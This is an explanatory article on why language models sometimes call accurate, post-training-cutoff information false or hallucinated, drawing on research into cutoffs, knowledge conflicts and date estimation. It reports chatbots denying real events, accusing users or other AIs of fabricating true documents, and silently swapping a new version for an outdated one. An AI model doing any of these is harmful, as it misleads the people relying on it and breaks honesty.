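# When language models call true information a hallucination

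## What it means to call true information a hallucination

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their best-known fault is hallucination, which means producing false statements that sound right, with no warning. They also sometimes make the opposite mistake, responding to accurate information by calling it wrong, fictional or made up. This typically happens when the information is newer than the text the model learned from, or contradicts that text.

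Suppose the makers of Harrow, a fictional database tool, release version 5.0 in August 2026. A month later, a programmer pastes the official release note, which is entirely accurate, into a chatbot and asks what she must change in her setup. The model replies that Harrow 5.0 does not exist, that 4.2 is the latest version, and that another AI system probably hallucinated the note.

### What the model had to go on

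A language model's training begins with pretraining, a long stage in which the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, as Anthropic's *Glossary* explains. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. The model's stored knowledge, which researchers call parametric knowledge, is whatever it can then state from its trained weights alone, without looking anything up.

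A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains nothing, or almost nothing. Events, products and texts from after that date are post-cutoff. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists a cutoff of July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.8. Someone using Haiku 4.5 in October 2026 would therefore be talking to a model with little or no record of the past year. If the chatbot in the example has a cutoff of January 2026, its stored knowledge includes Harrow 4.2 but nothing later.

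The model also draws on its context, which is everything it receives in the conversation, including instructions, the user's messages, documents and search results. The context often begins with a system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer or operator. If a product has live search, it fetches web pages during the conversation and adds them to the context without changing the model's weights. Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, the text in which they work towards an answer, and some products show users a summary of it.

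The programmer's release note in the context contradicts the model's stored knowledge about the latest version. Researchers call such a contradiction a knowledge conflict. In the example, the model relied on the older information.

### Which text is the hallucination

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Anthropic (2026) uses the word in much the same way in its public reports on the Claude models. The release note is not a hallucination under this definition, because it is true and people wrote it. The model's reply calling the note a hallucination is itself one, because it is a plausible but false statement that a model generated.

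After the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024, Meta's chatbot sometimes told users that the shooting had not happened. In *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses*, Kaplan (2024), Meta's head of global policy, classed those denials as hallucinations and attributed such errors to training data that predates the events. He also described a similar error in a separate system, Meta's matching software. After fact-checkers correctly flagged a doctored photograph of Trump, the software put the same label on the genuine photograph, which looked almost identical.

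Not all researchers define hallucination by whether a statement is true. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) treats hallucination as the opposite of faithfulness to a supplied source, which suits tasks such as summarising. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) splits hallucination into factuality hallucination, which is judged against the world, and faithfulness hallucination, which is judged against the instructions and the source. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice of definition affects what a test measures.

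*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) separates hallucination from factuality most strictly. It defines a hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data (extrinsic) or with the context (intrinsic), and factuality as correctness about the world. In one example, a model with a cutoff of September 2023 is asked about the latest Summer Olympics and names Tokyo. By December 2024 the right answer was Paris, but *HalluLens* does not count Tokyo as a hallucination because it matches the training data. (Another survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), does count answers that were once accurate but are now out of date.) In the other example, a document places the 2024 Games in Cape Town, and the user asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers Paris, which is true but is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document.

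The Cape Town example shows a difficulty in studying wrongful denial. A model contradicts its context both when it denies a genuine release note and when it corrects a bogus one, so a definition based on consistency with the context puts both replies in the same class. The replies differ only in whether the claim is true, so the truth-based definition works better here.

Another variant defines hallucinations as statements with no grounding in the training data or the prompt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind OpenAI's article, notes that its mathematical results also cover this variant because they assume error-free training data, and a false statement can't be grounded in data that contains only true ones. But a true statement can also lack grounding in the training data, as a statement about August 2026 does when the data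 ends in January. If the definition left out the prompt, every fact from after the training cutoff would count as a hallucination, which is roughly the mistake in the reply about Harrow.

### Four cases

A claim is true or false, and a model accepts or rejects it. That gives four cases:

| | The model accepts the claim | The model rejects the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **The claim is true** | Correct acceptance: it works from the genuine release note | False rejection: it replies that Harrow 5.0 does not exist |
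| **The claim is false** | False acceptance: it explains the features of a version that somebody made up | Correct rejection: it points out that nobody released such a version |

Researchers use different terms. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of models that check their own answers to questions about medical images, calls errors in the checking "false acceptance" and "false rejection". Other researchers use "negative bias" or "false negative problem" for related behaviour.

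False rejection is less common than approving a wrong answer, at least where researchers have measured both errors. In the medical study, the odds of a checking error were 56 times higher when the answer under review was wrong than when it was right, so the checker mostly failed by approving bad answers. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) found a similar pattern with news. It used 3,629 questions about dated events, with three passages written for each: one supporting the right answer, one supporting a planted false answer, and one leaving the question open. An LLM judge (a language model that grades the output of a person or another model) then compared each response with a reference answer, which the judge must treat as correct.

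Six models answered 1,802 questions about events after their training cutoff, using both their own knowledge and a passage that was either true or false. When the passage was false, they gave the answer planted in it in 72% to 94% of cases, depending on the model. When it was true, they gave the right answer in 72% to 87%. They therefore rejected the true passage in at most 13% to 28% of cases, since the remaining responses also include those where the model declined to answer or made an unrelated mistake. None of the six models is among the newest, and models may accept a short news-style passage more readily than a user's unsupported claim.

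### From silent correction to accusation

In the mildest form of false rejection, the model silently "corrects" the text. The programmer asks for a setup script for Harrow 5.0 and gets one for 4.2, or she asks for a summary of the note and finds the version number changed.

Models sometimes fall back on older facts even when they have learned the newer ones. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied cases where models had learned both an outdated fact and its replacement but still answered with the outdated one. When the researchers put a date in front of the prompt, the models gave the newer fact in 61% to 81% of these cases. The study concerns conflicts within stored knowledge, so it is only weak evidence about models that override a document.

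A stronger form is doubt, where the model helps with the task but adds that it knows of no version 5.0 and that the user may mean 4.2. This form is the hardest to classify because a remark that the version is unfamiliar is accurate. It becomes a false rejection when the model treats the unfamiliarity as evidence against the note and advises the user to keep following the old instructions until somebody corrects the "error".

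The next degree is flat denial, as in Meta's case, or when chatbots denied the capture of Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Accusation goes further, because the model also explains away the true information by claiming, for example, that the user is playing a trick, the page is a forgery, or another AI made it up. Google's Gemini 3 did this with a user who told it the year. A model can also blame something other than a person. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user complained that the model kept blaming his technical problem on a wrong date in his computing environment. Nobody seems to have checked this one user's report.

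The scale measures how much the model asserts, and asserting more does not necessarily cause more harm. The programmer can see an accusation and dispute it, but a script for the wrong version may go into use before anyone notices.

### Answers that resemble a false rejection

A model with a January cutoff and no live search cannot verify a release note from August, so it is right to reply "I cannot confirm this". OpenAI sorts answers to factual questions into accurate answers, errors and abstentions, and considers errors worse than abstentions. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its older model o4-mini abstained on 1% and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got 26% wrong. Their accuracy was nearly the same, at 24% and 22%.

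Fact-checkers draw the same line between "refuted" and "not enough information". An automated system's final verdict can hide which of the two the model chose. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) examines a system in which some of what looked like excessive abstention occurred because a judge model refuted the claim and a later rule withdrew the refutation.

Letting models abstain can also reduce their accuracy. Lai and Huang tested a prompt that told models to check whether the passage was reliable, then answer from it or abstain. On questions about events before the cutoff, GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, and nearly all the correct answers it lost became abstentions. One question asked which caucus US representatives Greene and Gosar tried to form in April 2021. Under this prompt, o4-mini abstained when the passage gave the right name but adopted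 the planted name when the passage was false. The researchers label abstentions "Reject", which can be confusing because a model that abstains is withholding an answer, not declaring the true passage false.

A model that refuses a request, usually on safety grounds, takes no position on whether a claim is true. The Meta episode involved both refusal and denial. Kaplan explained that the company had programmed its chatbot to give a generic non-answer about the shooting, but the chatbot sometimes denied the event instead. Anthropic tests for refusals separately. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 0.33% of legitimate questions about elections, but this figure doesn't measure how often it denies true statements.

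The remaining case is correct rejection, which developers want more of. If a user asks why Harrow's makers withdrew version 3, and they never did, the model should point that out. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party digest of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, that model handled false premises honestly 80.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But a correct rejection and a false one can use the same words. For example, "There is no version 5.0" is a useful warning in July 2026 but an error in September. A test built only from false premises would also give full marks to a model that rejected every premise, including true ones.

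### Why the error is easy to miss

When a model confidently says that something real does not exist, it appears to have checked carefully. People who have heard for years that chatbots invent things tend to welcome one that questions a doubtful claim. An invented fact at least gives a suspicious reader something to look up.

The people who can most easily spot the error are those who least need the model's answer. A programmer who installed Harrow 5.0 this morning will see the mistake at once. Her manager, who received the note by e-mail and wants to know whether it is genuine, may believe the model and delete the note. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test of how models handle concepts that do not exist, notes that specialised terms are common in fields such as healthcare and law, where people turn to models because they lack the expertise themselves. That study is about false acceptance, but users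 depend on the model in the same way when it denies something real. A user who believes the denial has no reason to complain, so complaints will undercount these errors.

Common tests of honesty can also miss this error. Anthropic asks its models factual questions on 41 subjects, without web access, and marks each answer as right, wrong or declined. This is a sensible way to catch a model making up facts when it answers from memory. But the test gives the model no new documents, so it has no true text to mistake for a hallucination.

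## Why having no record of something does not show it is false

When the chatbot replies that Harrow 5.0 does not exist, its reply depends on an argument that it leaves unstated:

1. If Harrow 5.0 were real, I would know of it.
2. I do not know of it.
3. Therefore Harrow 5.0 is not real.

Historians call this an argument from silence, because it treats a missing record as evidence that nothing happened. The argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if both premises are. A model may not go through these steps, but its denial is justified only if both premises are true. The chatbot does lack information about version 5.0, but the premise that it would have this information if the version existed is false.

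### When a model would know

A true claim reaches a model's stored knowledge only if somebody writes about it before the training cutoff, the developer includes that text in the training data, and the model learns it well enough to recall it.

A model can treat having no record of an event as strong evidence against a user's claim that it happened, if the event would have been famous and widely documented. If a US president had resigned in 1985, for example, forty years of newspapers, biographies and textbooks would almost certainly have mentioned it.

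Events after a model's training cutoff leave no record in its training data, however famous they become. Coverage is also thin for the last months before the cutoff, because people go on writing about an event for years. A model whose data ends in January 2026 has at most a few weeks of text about December 2025, and none of the later analyses, court cases and encyclopedia entries.

Private and local facts may never appear in public text. If the programmer's employer runs its own modified version of Harrow, an outside company's model will have no record of it, whatever its training cutoff.

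A model may be unable to recall an obscure subject even if it is old and public. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, for facts about them. They labelled an item "unknown" when the model got every tested fact about it wrong. All these items have public entries, so the models' failure to recall them is not evidence that they don't exist.

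Outsiders can rarely tell whether the training data lacked a fact or the model failed to learn it. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses invented names instead of obscure real ones because nobody can establish whether the obscure ones appeared in the training text.

A model can also be wrong about what it knows. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an "unknown" item, it leaned towards "yes". This mistake leads to made-up facts more than to false rejections, but it also makes a model less reliable when it says it doesn't know something.

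### How much silence should count

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change the probability of a claim. Here the evidence is that the model has no record of the claim in its stored knowledge. The numbers that follow are illustrative, not measurements.

Suppose that 90% of pasted official notices are true, that a false claim never leaves a record, and that a true claim on a well-covered subject goes unrecorded 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 notices on such subjects, 900 are true, and the model has no record of 45 of them. It also has no record of the 100 false ones. The probability that a notice with no record is true is therefore 45 out of 145, or about 0.31.

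If *u* stands for the chance that a true claim goes unrecorded, the general formula is:

P(true, given no record) = 0.9*u* / (0.9*u* + 0.1)

| When the claim dates from | Chance that a true claim goes unrecorded | Probability that the notice is true, given no record |
|---|---|---|
| Long before the cutoff, on a well-covered subject | 5% | 0.31 |
| Shortly before the cutoff | 60% | 0.84 |
| After the cutoff | 100% | 0.90 |

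The model has no record of any claim from after its cutoff, true or false. A missing record therefore doesn't change the probability that the notice is true, which stays at 0.9. With these numbers, a missing record would make a notice more likely to be false than true only if fewer than one in nine true claims went unrecorded.

Hoaxes and rumours produce plenty of text, so assuming that false claims never leave a record favours the sceptic. The more often false claims do leave records, the less a missing record counts against a new claim.

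Having no record of a post-cutoff claim is no reason to believe it either. An anonymous post with a 30% chance of being true still has a 30% chance after the model finds no record of it. The 0.9 in the example comes from the reliability of official notices, so doubting the notice requires a reason to doubt its source. Picking the right row of the table also requires a rough idea of today's date, which models often get wrong.

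Researchers also treat the lack of a record as evidence that something doesn't exist, sometimes with good reason. *PhantomBench* creates plausible terms by recombining parts of real ones, discards any that appear in a web-scale collection of text, and treats the rest as non-existent. This is fairly safe, because the new terms are unlikely to be real even before the search, and searching a collection of text is more reliable than a model's recall. Even so, the result holds only up to the date of the collection, since a company could later give one of those names to a real product.

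### No record, an outdated record and a permanent contradiction

Suppose a user mentions that Harrow's makers opened an office in Lisbon last month, and the model has no record of this. The model has no evidence for or against the claim, so the accurate reply is that it can't tell whether it is true.

Often the model has a record that conflicts with the claim but may be out of date, as can happen with latest versions, office-holders, prices and laws. The chatbot's information that 4.2 is the latest version of Harrow was correct in January 2026, and it became an error because the model left out the date. How much weight such a record deserves depends on its age and on how fast that kind of fact changes. After eight months, a version number is weak evidence of the current version, but a record of who is king is still fairly strong evidence.

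Some contradictions remain no matter how much time passes. If the release note gave a total of 150 dollars for three licences at 40 dollars each, the sum would be wrong on any date. A model can also safely reject a claim that the first Moon landing took place in 1975.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, similarly sorted about 10,000 invented facts by how strongly each one contradicted what a model had learned. They wanted to train the model to accept whatever its prompt stated. "Egregious" facts, such as the claim that light travels slower than sound in air, contradict things the model knows well. Other groups contain subtler errors and false versions of events before the training cutoff. For facts dated after the cutoff, they write, the model "has no prior to overcome".

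A model's lack of any record of an event after its training cutoff is not evidence against a claim about that event, but its general knowledge can be. In one of the after-cutoff examples, the physics laboratory CERN announces a new fundamental force in March 2026. The model has no record of an announcement, but what it has learned about physics makes such a discovery unlikely. In Bayesian terms, the claim starts with a low probability, and the missing record does not change it.

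A single sentence can also combine a new event with a claim that contradicts a fixed fact. Another of the invented facts is that Tom Hanks announced his retirement in February 2026, at the age of 67, to run a pottery business. A model with an earlier cutoff has no record of a retirement, but Hanks was born in July 1956, so he was 69 that February. The model can fairly point out the wrong age, though this would not settle whether he retired, because genuine news reports contain such errors too.

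Scientific findings are harder to classify. Until the 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren then showed that a bacterium causes most of them. Their finding might seem to permanently contradict the record of a model trained on text from 1980, since the cause of ulcers had not changed. But the evidence had changed, so the model's record was out of date. A contradiction is permanent only if the fact cannot change and new evidence could not overturn the record.

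A new name can make a familiar thing look unknown. The New Hebrides became independent in 1980 under the name Vanuatu. A model with a training cutoff in 1979 would have no record of "Vanuatu" but plenty of information about the islands. If it replied that no such country existed, it would be treating the absence of the name from its training data as proof that the country was invented.

A retraction changes a paper's standing, though not the fact that it was published. In 1998, *The Lancet* published Andrew Wakefield's paper suggesting a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, and in 2010 the journal fully retracted it. A model with a 2009 cutoff should therefore be open to a retraction notice, even though its training data lists the paper as published. Official results can also change. Record books listed Lance Armstrong as the winner of seven Tours de France until cycling's governing body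 stripped him of the titles in 2012.

### How a model registers an unfamiliar name

Ferrando and colleagues also studied what happens inside a model when it processes a name it cannot recall anything about. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate signals, some of which researchers can interpret. One signal was active almost only on names the model could recall facts about, and another almost only on names it could not. The same two signals made this distinction for players, films, cities and songs.

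The "unknown" signal does not separate real things from non-existent ones. It was active both on real Wikidata items that the model could not recall and on made-up names such as "Michael Joordan" and the film *20 Angry Men*. It was also often active on new songs. In a test of 283 titles released after August 2024, when the models' cutoffs had passed, it was active on 53% in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The "known" signal was active on 6%, 22% and 13%, respectively. Some of the titles may have appeared in the training data anyway, since songs often reuse common phrases.

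The researchers tested whether rare words could explain the result, because unfamiliar names tend to contain unusual combinations of letters. In a large sample of web text, the signals had almost no correlation with how predictable each word was (0.07 or less).

The signals also affect the model's answers. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" signal, Gemma 2 2B declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unfamiliar items, and even one about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" signal made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The effects were smaller in the other two models.

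In one test, the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B where the basketball player Leo Barnhorst was born. Without any interference, the model wrongly answered Berlin. As the researchers increased the "unknown" signal, it replied that it had no access to such information, and then that it could find nothing about a player of that name. At even higher settings, it asked for the correct spelling and suggested that the user meant "Leo Barnhart", although the original spelling was correct. Those last settings are well beyond the range used in the main experiments, but they show that the same signal can lead the model either to admit that it doesn't know or to "correct" something true.

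Researchers who traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku found that the signals that lead it to decline to answer are active by default in conversations with users. When the model recognises a name, such as Michael Jordan, other signals suppress them. When the name is unfamiliar, they stay active. On this account, the model can detect things it recognises but has no detector for things that do not exist.

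The signals that lead Claude 3.5 Haiku to decline are active both when it says it lacks information and when it disputes the premise of a question. This overlap might help explain how the model goes from "I don't know of this" to "this does not exist", although the experiments did not test that. The experiments also captured only part of the mechanism, since strengthening the signals for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline a question about Michael Jordan.

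### Asking a model whether something is real or fictional

Whether a model recognises a name is separate from whether the thing is real. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) draws this distinction by testing two kinds of unreal thing: places and diseases from published fiction, which probably appear in models' training data, and newly generated names, which do not. A model may recognise Gotham City and correctly class it as fictional, but have no record of Harrow 5.0, which is real within the example.

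Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, devised a direct test of which things a model treats as real. They ask a question such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional?", begin the answer with "It is", and compare the model's probabilities for "real" and "fictional" as the next word. The score is the share of their combined probability that goes to "real", averaged over seven wordings and several system prompts.

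The names include real ones such as Marie Curie and penicillin, famous fictional ones such as Narnia, and made-up ones such as Orrenhaus Labs. On a sample of 40 names from each group, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B gave the real names an average score of 91% and the made-up ones 6%. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B gave them 92% and 21%. Sutradhar and Roger used a version with matched pairs, such as the mineral olivine and the made-up mineral orrenite. The smaller Qwen3-8B scored the real names at 95% and the made-up ones at 1%.

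These results show that models can separate well-documented things from made-up ones. They provide little evidence about new things, because the real names in both lists already have a long record. Nutter and colleagues also selected their material to suit the unmodified models, keeping seven of 15 wordings and dropping five names that Llama misjudged. This made sense for measuring how further training changes a model's judgement, but it raises the starting scores.

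How well a model separates real names from made-up ones depends heavily on how the question is worded. Asking Qwen3-14B "Is it real or imaginary?" separated them by 92 percentage points. In an early trial, asking whether the thing "actually exists" separated them by only 13.

The test also has no "I don't know" option, so it records even an uncertain model as choosing "real" or "fictional". For more than half of the wordings, these two answers typically had a combined probability below 5%, so the model would probably have continued with something else. As a check, the researchers let the models write freely and had an LLM judge sort the replies into real, fictional and unknown. A reply that something was "not a widely recognized entity" counted as unknown. For one group of retrained Llama models, the judge classified about two thirds of the replies about made-up names as unknown.

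Further training can change a model's judgment of a name without giving it any new information about that name. Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on synthetic documents featuring an invented company called Nexus Research. The average score for unrelated made-up names rose from 6% to 60%, while the score for real names stayed at about 91%. The training taught the model nothing about Orrenhaus Labs, but it changed how the model treats names it has no record of, much like raising the starting probability in the Bayes example without adding evidence.

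### Telling a new name from an invented one

Suppose that in August 2026 Harrow's makers are choosing between the names "Harrow 5.0" and "Harrow Next". A model whose training data ended in January has the same weights whichever name they pick. Given only the two names, it will respond the same way in either case, so its weights cannot be used to determine which name is real.

The model can still guess from the name whether a release is real, since "Harrow 5.0" is a more plausible successor to 4.2 than "Harrow Banana". But the guess can be wrong, because people can give invented releases plausible names and some real names sound odd. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) therefore tests models on real places whose names sound made up, such as Vanuatu, as well as on invented places such as Karvistan.

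Obscure things from before the cutoff are a different problem, because they may have left faint traces in the weights. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) examines this in Bielik, a family of Polish language models, using names of athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each category has 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 fabricated names.

Such comparisons can mislead if the fabricated names are longer. In the Bielik study, the number of pieces into which a model splits a name was alone enough to separate famous from fabricated athletes somewhat better than chance, scoring 0.68 with the smaller models and 0.61 with the larger ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers control for this, but without that control, a method that only detects long names could appear to detect fabrication. Even a reliable way to recognise obscure villages would not help with a product released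 after the cutoff, because the product has left no trace in the model.

Bang and colleagues use invented names to represent anything outside a model's training data. One of their prompts asks about *Penapis lusitanica*, an animal that does not exist. A model would also have no record of a real animal that zoologists named last month. If it denied that both exist, it would be right about the invented animal but wrong about the new one. To tell them apart, the model needs evidence from outside its weights, such as a zoologist's published description.

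## How a model judges what year it is

A language model's weights don't change after release, so they can't track how much time has passed. The model can read today's date if the context includes it, as system prompts often do. Otherwise, it has to infer the date from clues, such as the dates in a pasted document, or fall back on whatever date its training makes most likely.

The date affects how much a missing record should count against a claim. If the chatbot places the present in September 2026 and the end of its training data in January, it should expect to have no record of Harrow's August release. If it places the present in late 2025, the release note seems to come from the future, and the only explanations left are a mistake, a forgery or fiction.

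A model has to estimate both when its training data ends and what the date is now. Models tend to place both too early.

### The gap between cutoff and use

Developers spend the months after the cutoff on further training and testing, so a model is already out of date when it is released. The gaps below run from the end of a model's cutoff month to its release.

| Model | Training cutoff | Release | Approximate gap |
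|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 5½ months |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | January 2026 | 16 April 2026 | 2½ months |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 28 May 2026 | 4 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 4 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | September 2026 | 2 to 3 months |

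The cutoffs come from the developers' documentation: Anthropic's help page for the first four models, its *Claude Fable 5.1* and *Models overview* for the two newer Claude models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic also gives the release dates of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. The other release dates come from two third-party lists, systems-analysis.ru's *Anthropic's large language models* and *GPT-6 Models by OpenAI*.

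Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) noted in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that training cutoffs were moving closer to release dates. The version of GPT-4o they tested came out in August 2024, about nine months after its October 2023 cutoff.

Most of the gap between a model's training cutoff and the date of a conversation now builds up after release. According to Anthropic's page for Fable 5.1, the company will not retire the model before 1 September 2027. If people used it evenly over the year between its release and that date, the average conversation would take place around 1 March 2027, eight months after its cutoff. Without other clues, that would be the model's best guess at the date. If it guessed its cutoff date instead, it would be too early in every conversation.

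A model cannot learn its own release date from its training data, because the release comes later. It could learn from earlier models that release usually comes several months after the training data ends, but to estimate its own release date from that, it would first have to know when its own data ends.

### Why the data seems to end too early

Thin coverage of the last months before the cutoff can mislead a model about when its data ends. Suppose writers produce 40 articles about a month's events during that month, and five more in each of the following 12 months. Training data that ends with January 2026 would contain 100 articles about January 2025, 70 about July 2025 and only 40 about January 2026. A model that judged its cutoff by where coverage thins out would place it months too early.

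Old copies of web pages add to the problem. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the developer's reported cutoff from what it calls the effective cutoff. For a source that changes over time, such as Wikipedia, the effective cutoff is the date of the version the model fits best.

To find each model's effective cutoff, researchers collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured the model's perplexity on them. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A value of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words. The effective cutoff is the month with the lowest perplexity.

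For models trained on the Pile, a collection of text from 2020, this method gave March 2020, the date of the collection's Wikipedia copy. The RedPajama model's training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model best fitted the mid-2019 versions of the articles.

The researchers traced the discrepancy to Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text for pretraining. A crawl from 2023 contains copies of Wikipedia articles from as far back as 2016, because other websites republish them without updating them. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training data were versions from before 2023. The software that developers use to remove duplicates missed copies that differed only in details such as spacing or citation numbers.

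The training data for another model, Falcon-RW, ran to early 2023. Its developers had excluded Wikipedia's own site, but the data still contained Wikipedia text from other sites. The model best fitted the Wikipedia articles of January 2020.

These models are old, and the method measures wording more than knowledge. A model can fit the 2019 text of an article best and still recall events from 2022. But old copies are a particular problem for facts that change, because each one repeats the outdated answer.

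*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) later measured this lag directly in two small open models, OLMo 2 1B and 7B, using 18 facts that change regularly, such as the most recent host of the Summer Olympics. The models' training data ended in December 2023. Before post-training, they gave the answer current at that date for 4% of the prompts and a real but older answer for 81%. After post-training, they declined to answer 54% of the time. If Harrow followed this pattern, a model might name version 4.0 as the latest even though its training data included 4.2.

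### Why a model's own account of its cutoff is unreliable

A model cannot search its training data for the latest date. When a user asks for its cutoff, the model answers from what it learned in training. That may include examples from the developer that state a cutoff, but also web pages about other models.

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) lists the answers of 35 models beside the developers' published dates, where available. Of the 23 models with a published date, 17 gave an earlier date, six gave the same date, and none gave a later one. The errors ranged from a month to almost three years.

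The largest errors came from OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which gave September 2021 although OpenAI's date was July 2024. September 2021 was the cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also gave it as one of its answers. These models may have learned the date from the many ChatGPT conversations people posted online, though the researchers did not test this.

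Pęzik and colleagues measured where the models' knowledge really ended by asking each model 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven for every week. They chose questions whose answers were hard to predict, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. An LLM judge scored each answer from 0 to 2 against a reference answer. The researchers then used a statistical procedure to find the dates when a model's average score dropped abruptly.

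Many models had more than one such drop. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. The second drop fits Anthropic's published cutoff of January 2025, while the model's own answer for its cutoff was April 2024. Google's Gemma 3 27B had drops in February 2023 and May 2024, and Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B had three. The researchers suggest that these partial cutoffs may correspond to different stages of training, with less data from the later periods.

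That explanation is doubtful for the earliest drops. Eleven models from nine developers had their first drop between 19 and 26 February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have all ended a stage of training in the same week. The questions may have become harder at that point, or every developer may have had less news text available. Either way, Claude Sonnet 4 had only patchy recall of the almost two years before its cutoff, so its failure to recall an event from that period would be weak evidence that the event didn't happen.

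A low score can also mean the model declined to answer. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 47% of the questions about the middle period. Some developers train their models to decline questions about events after a stated cutoff, and such a model may decline even when it has learned the answer.

GPT-4o's belief about its training cutoff may have led it to deny an event it had learned about. When Paleka and colleagues asked it when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it replied that there was no public record of a specific meeting between them that year. When they added a system prompt giving its cutoff as November 2023 instead of October, it correctly answered that the two had met in San Francisco on 15 November. The researchers could not rule out a guess, since in October the press was already discussing a possible visit.

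A model can even judge the current date to be earlier than the end of its own training data. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite a September 2025 post by the programmer Simon Willison, who had asked Google's image model Nano Banana for the key events of December 2024. The model replied that this date was in the future, although its documented cutoff was June 2025.

The cutoff date a developer publishes is better evidence than the model's own answer, but it is not exact. Paleka and colleagues point out that developers publish a cutoff to warn users about outdated answers, and that it may cover only the pretraining data. Text collected later for post-training can contain newer information.

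### The year a model states and the year its verbs imply

Verb tense can also show which year a model treats as the present. English speakers continue "In 1960 there" with "was" or "were", and "In 2090 there" with "will". Van Adrichem and colleagues used this difference to distinguish two notions of the current year.

They call the first the associative year. They give the model the words "In [year] there" for each year in a range, and compare the probability that the next word is a past verb (was, were) with the probability that it is a present or future one (is, are, will). The associative year is the first year *y* for which:

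P(was or were, given "In *y* there") < P(is, are or will, given "In *y* there")

The declarative year is the year a model gives when asked what year it is. The researchers gave each model ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?", and averaged the years in its answers.

In 13 base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training, the associative year differed from the year of the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method of Cheng and colleagues. The associative year was right for four models, too early for eight and a year late for one. The perplexity method's dates were too early for all 13, by as much as 63 months.

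The associative year reflects a model's pretraining text. The developers of OLMo 2 trained it first on a large collection of web text and then on a smaller, more carefully chosen one. Between the two stages, the associative year rose from 2021 to 2023 in the 1B model and from 2022 to 2024 in the 7B model. The researchers also counted which verbs appeared alongside which years in the two collections, and the year implied by those counts rose as well.

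The declarative year settles later, during supervised fine-tuning. This is the first step of post-training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. During pretraining, the ten prompts produced different years from the same model, with averages between 2011 and 2016. After supervised fine-tuning, both OLMo 2 models gave 2023 on every prompt, and the later steps of post-training barely changed this.

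To find out why, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning of the 1B model with altered examples. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which removed all the years, the model still answered consistently, but it said 2021. When they shifted all the years in the examples by a fixed amount, the model's answer shifted with them, even as far as 2223. Fine-tuning teaches the model to give a single answer, and the dates in the examples largely determine which year it names.

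### Changing one year without changing the other

The researchers then tried to move both years to a chosen target. They stated the year in the system prompt, fine-tuned the model on shifted years, or edited its weights directly. These are the results for versions of OLMo 2 1B:

| Method | Stated year matched the target | Year implied by verb tense matched the target |
|---|---|---|
| Year in the system prompt | 94.6% of 351 target years | 1.7% of 351 target years |
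| Fine-tuning on shifted years | 7 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models |
| Weight edits aimed at the stated year | 8 of 8 models | 0 of 8 models |
| Weight edits aimed at verb tense | 0 of 8 models | 5 of 8 models |

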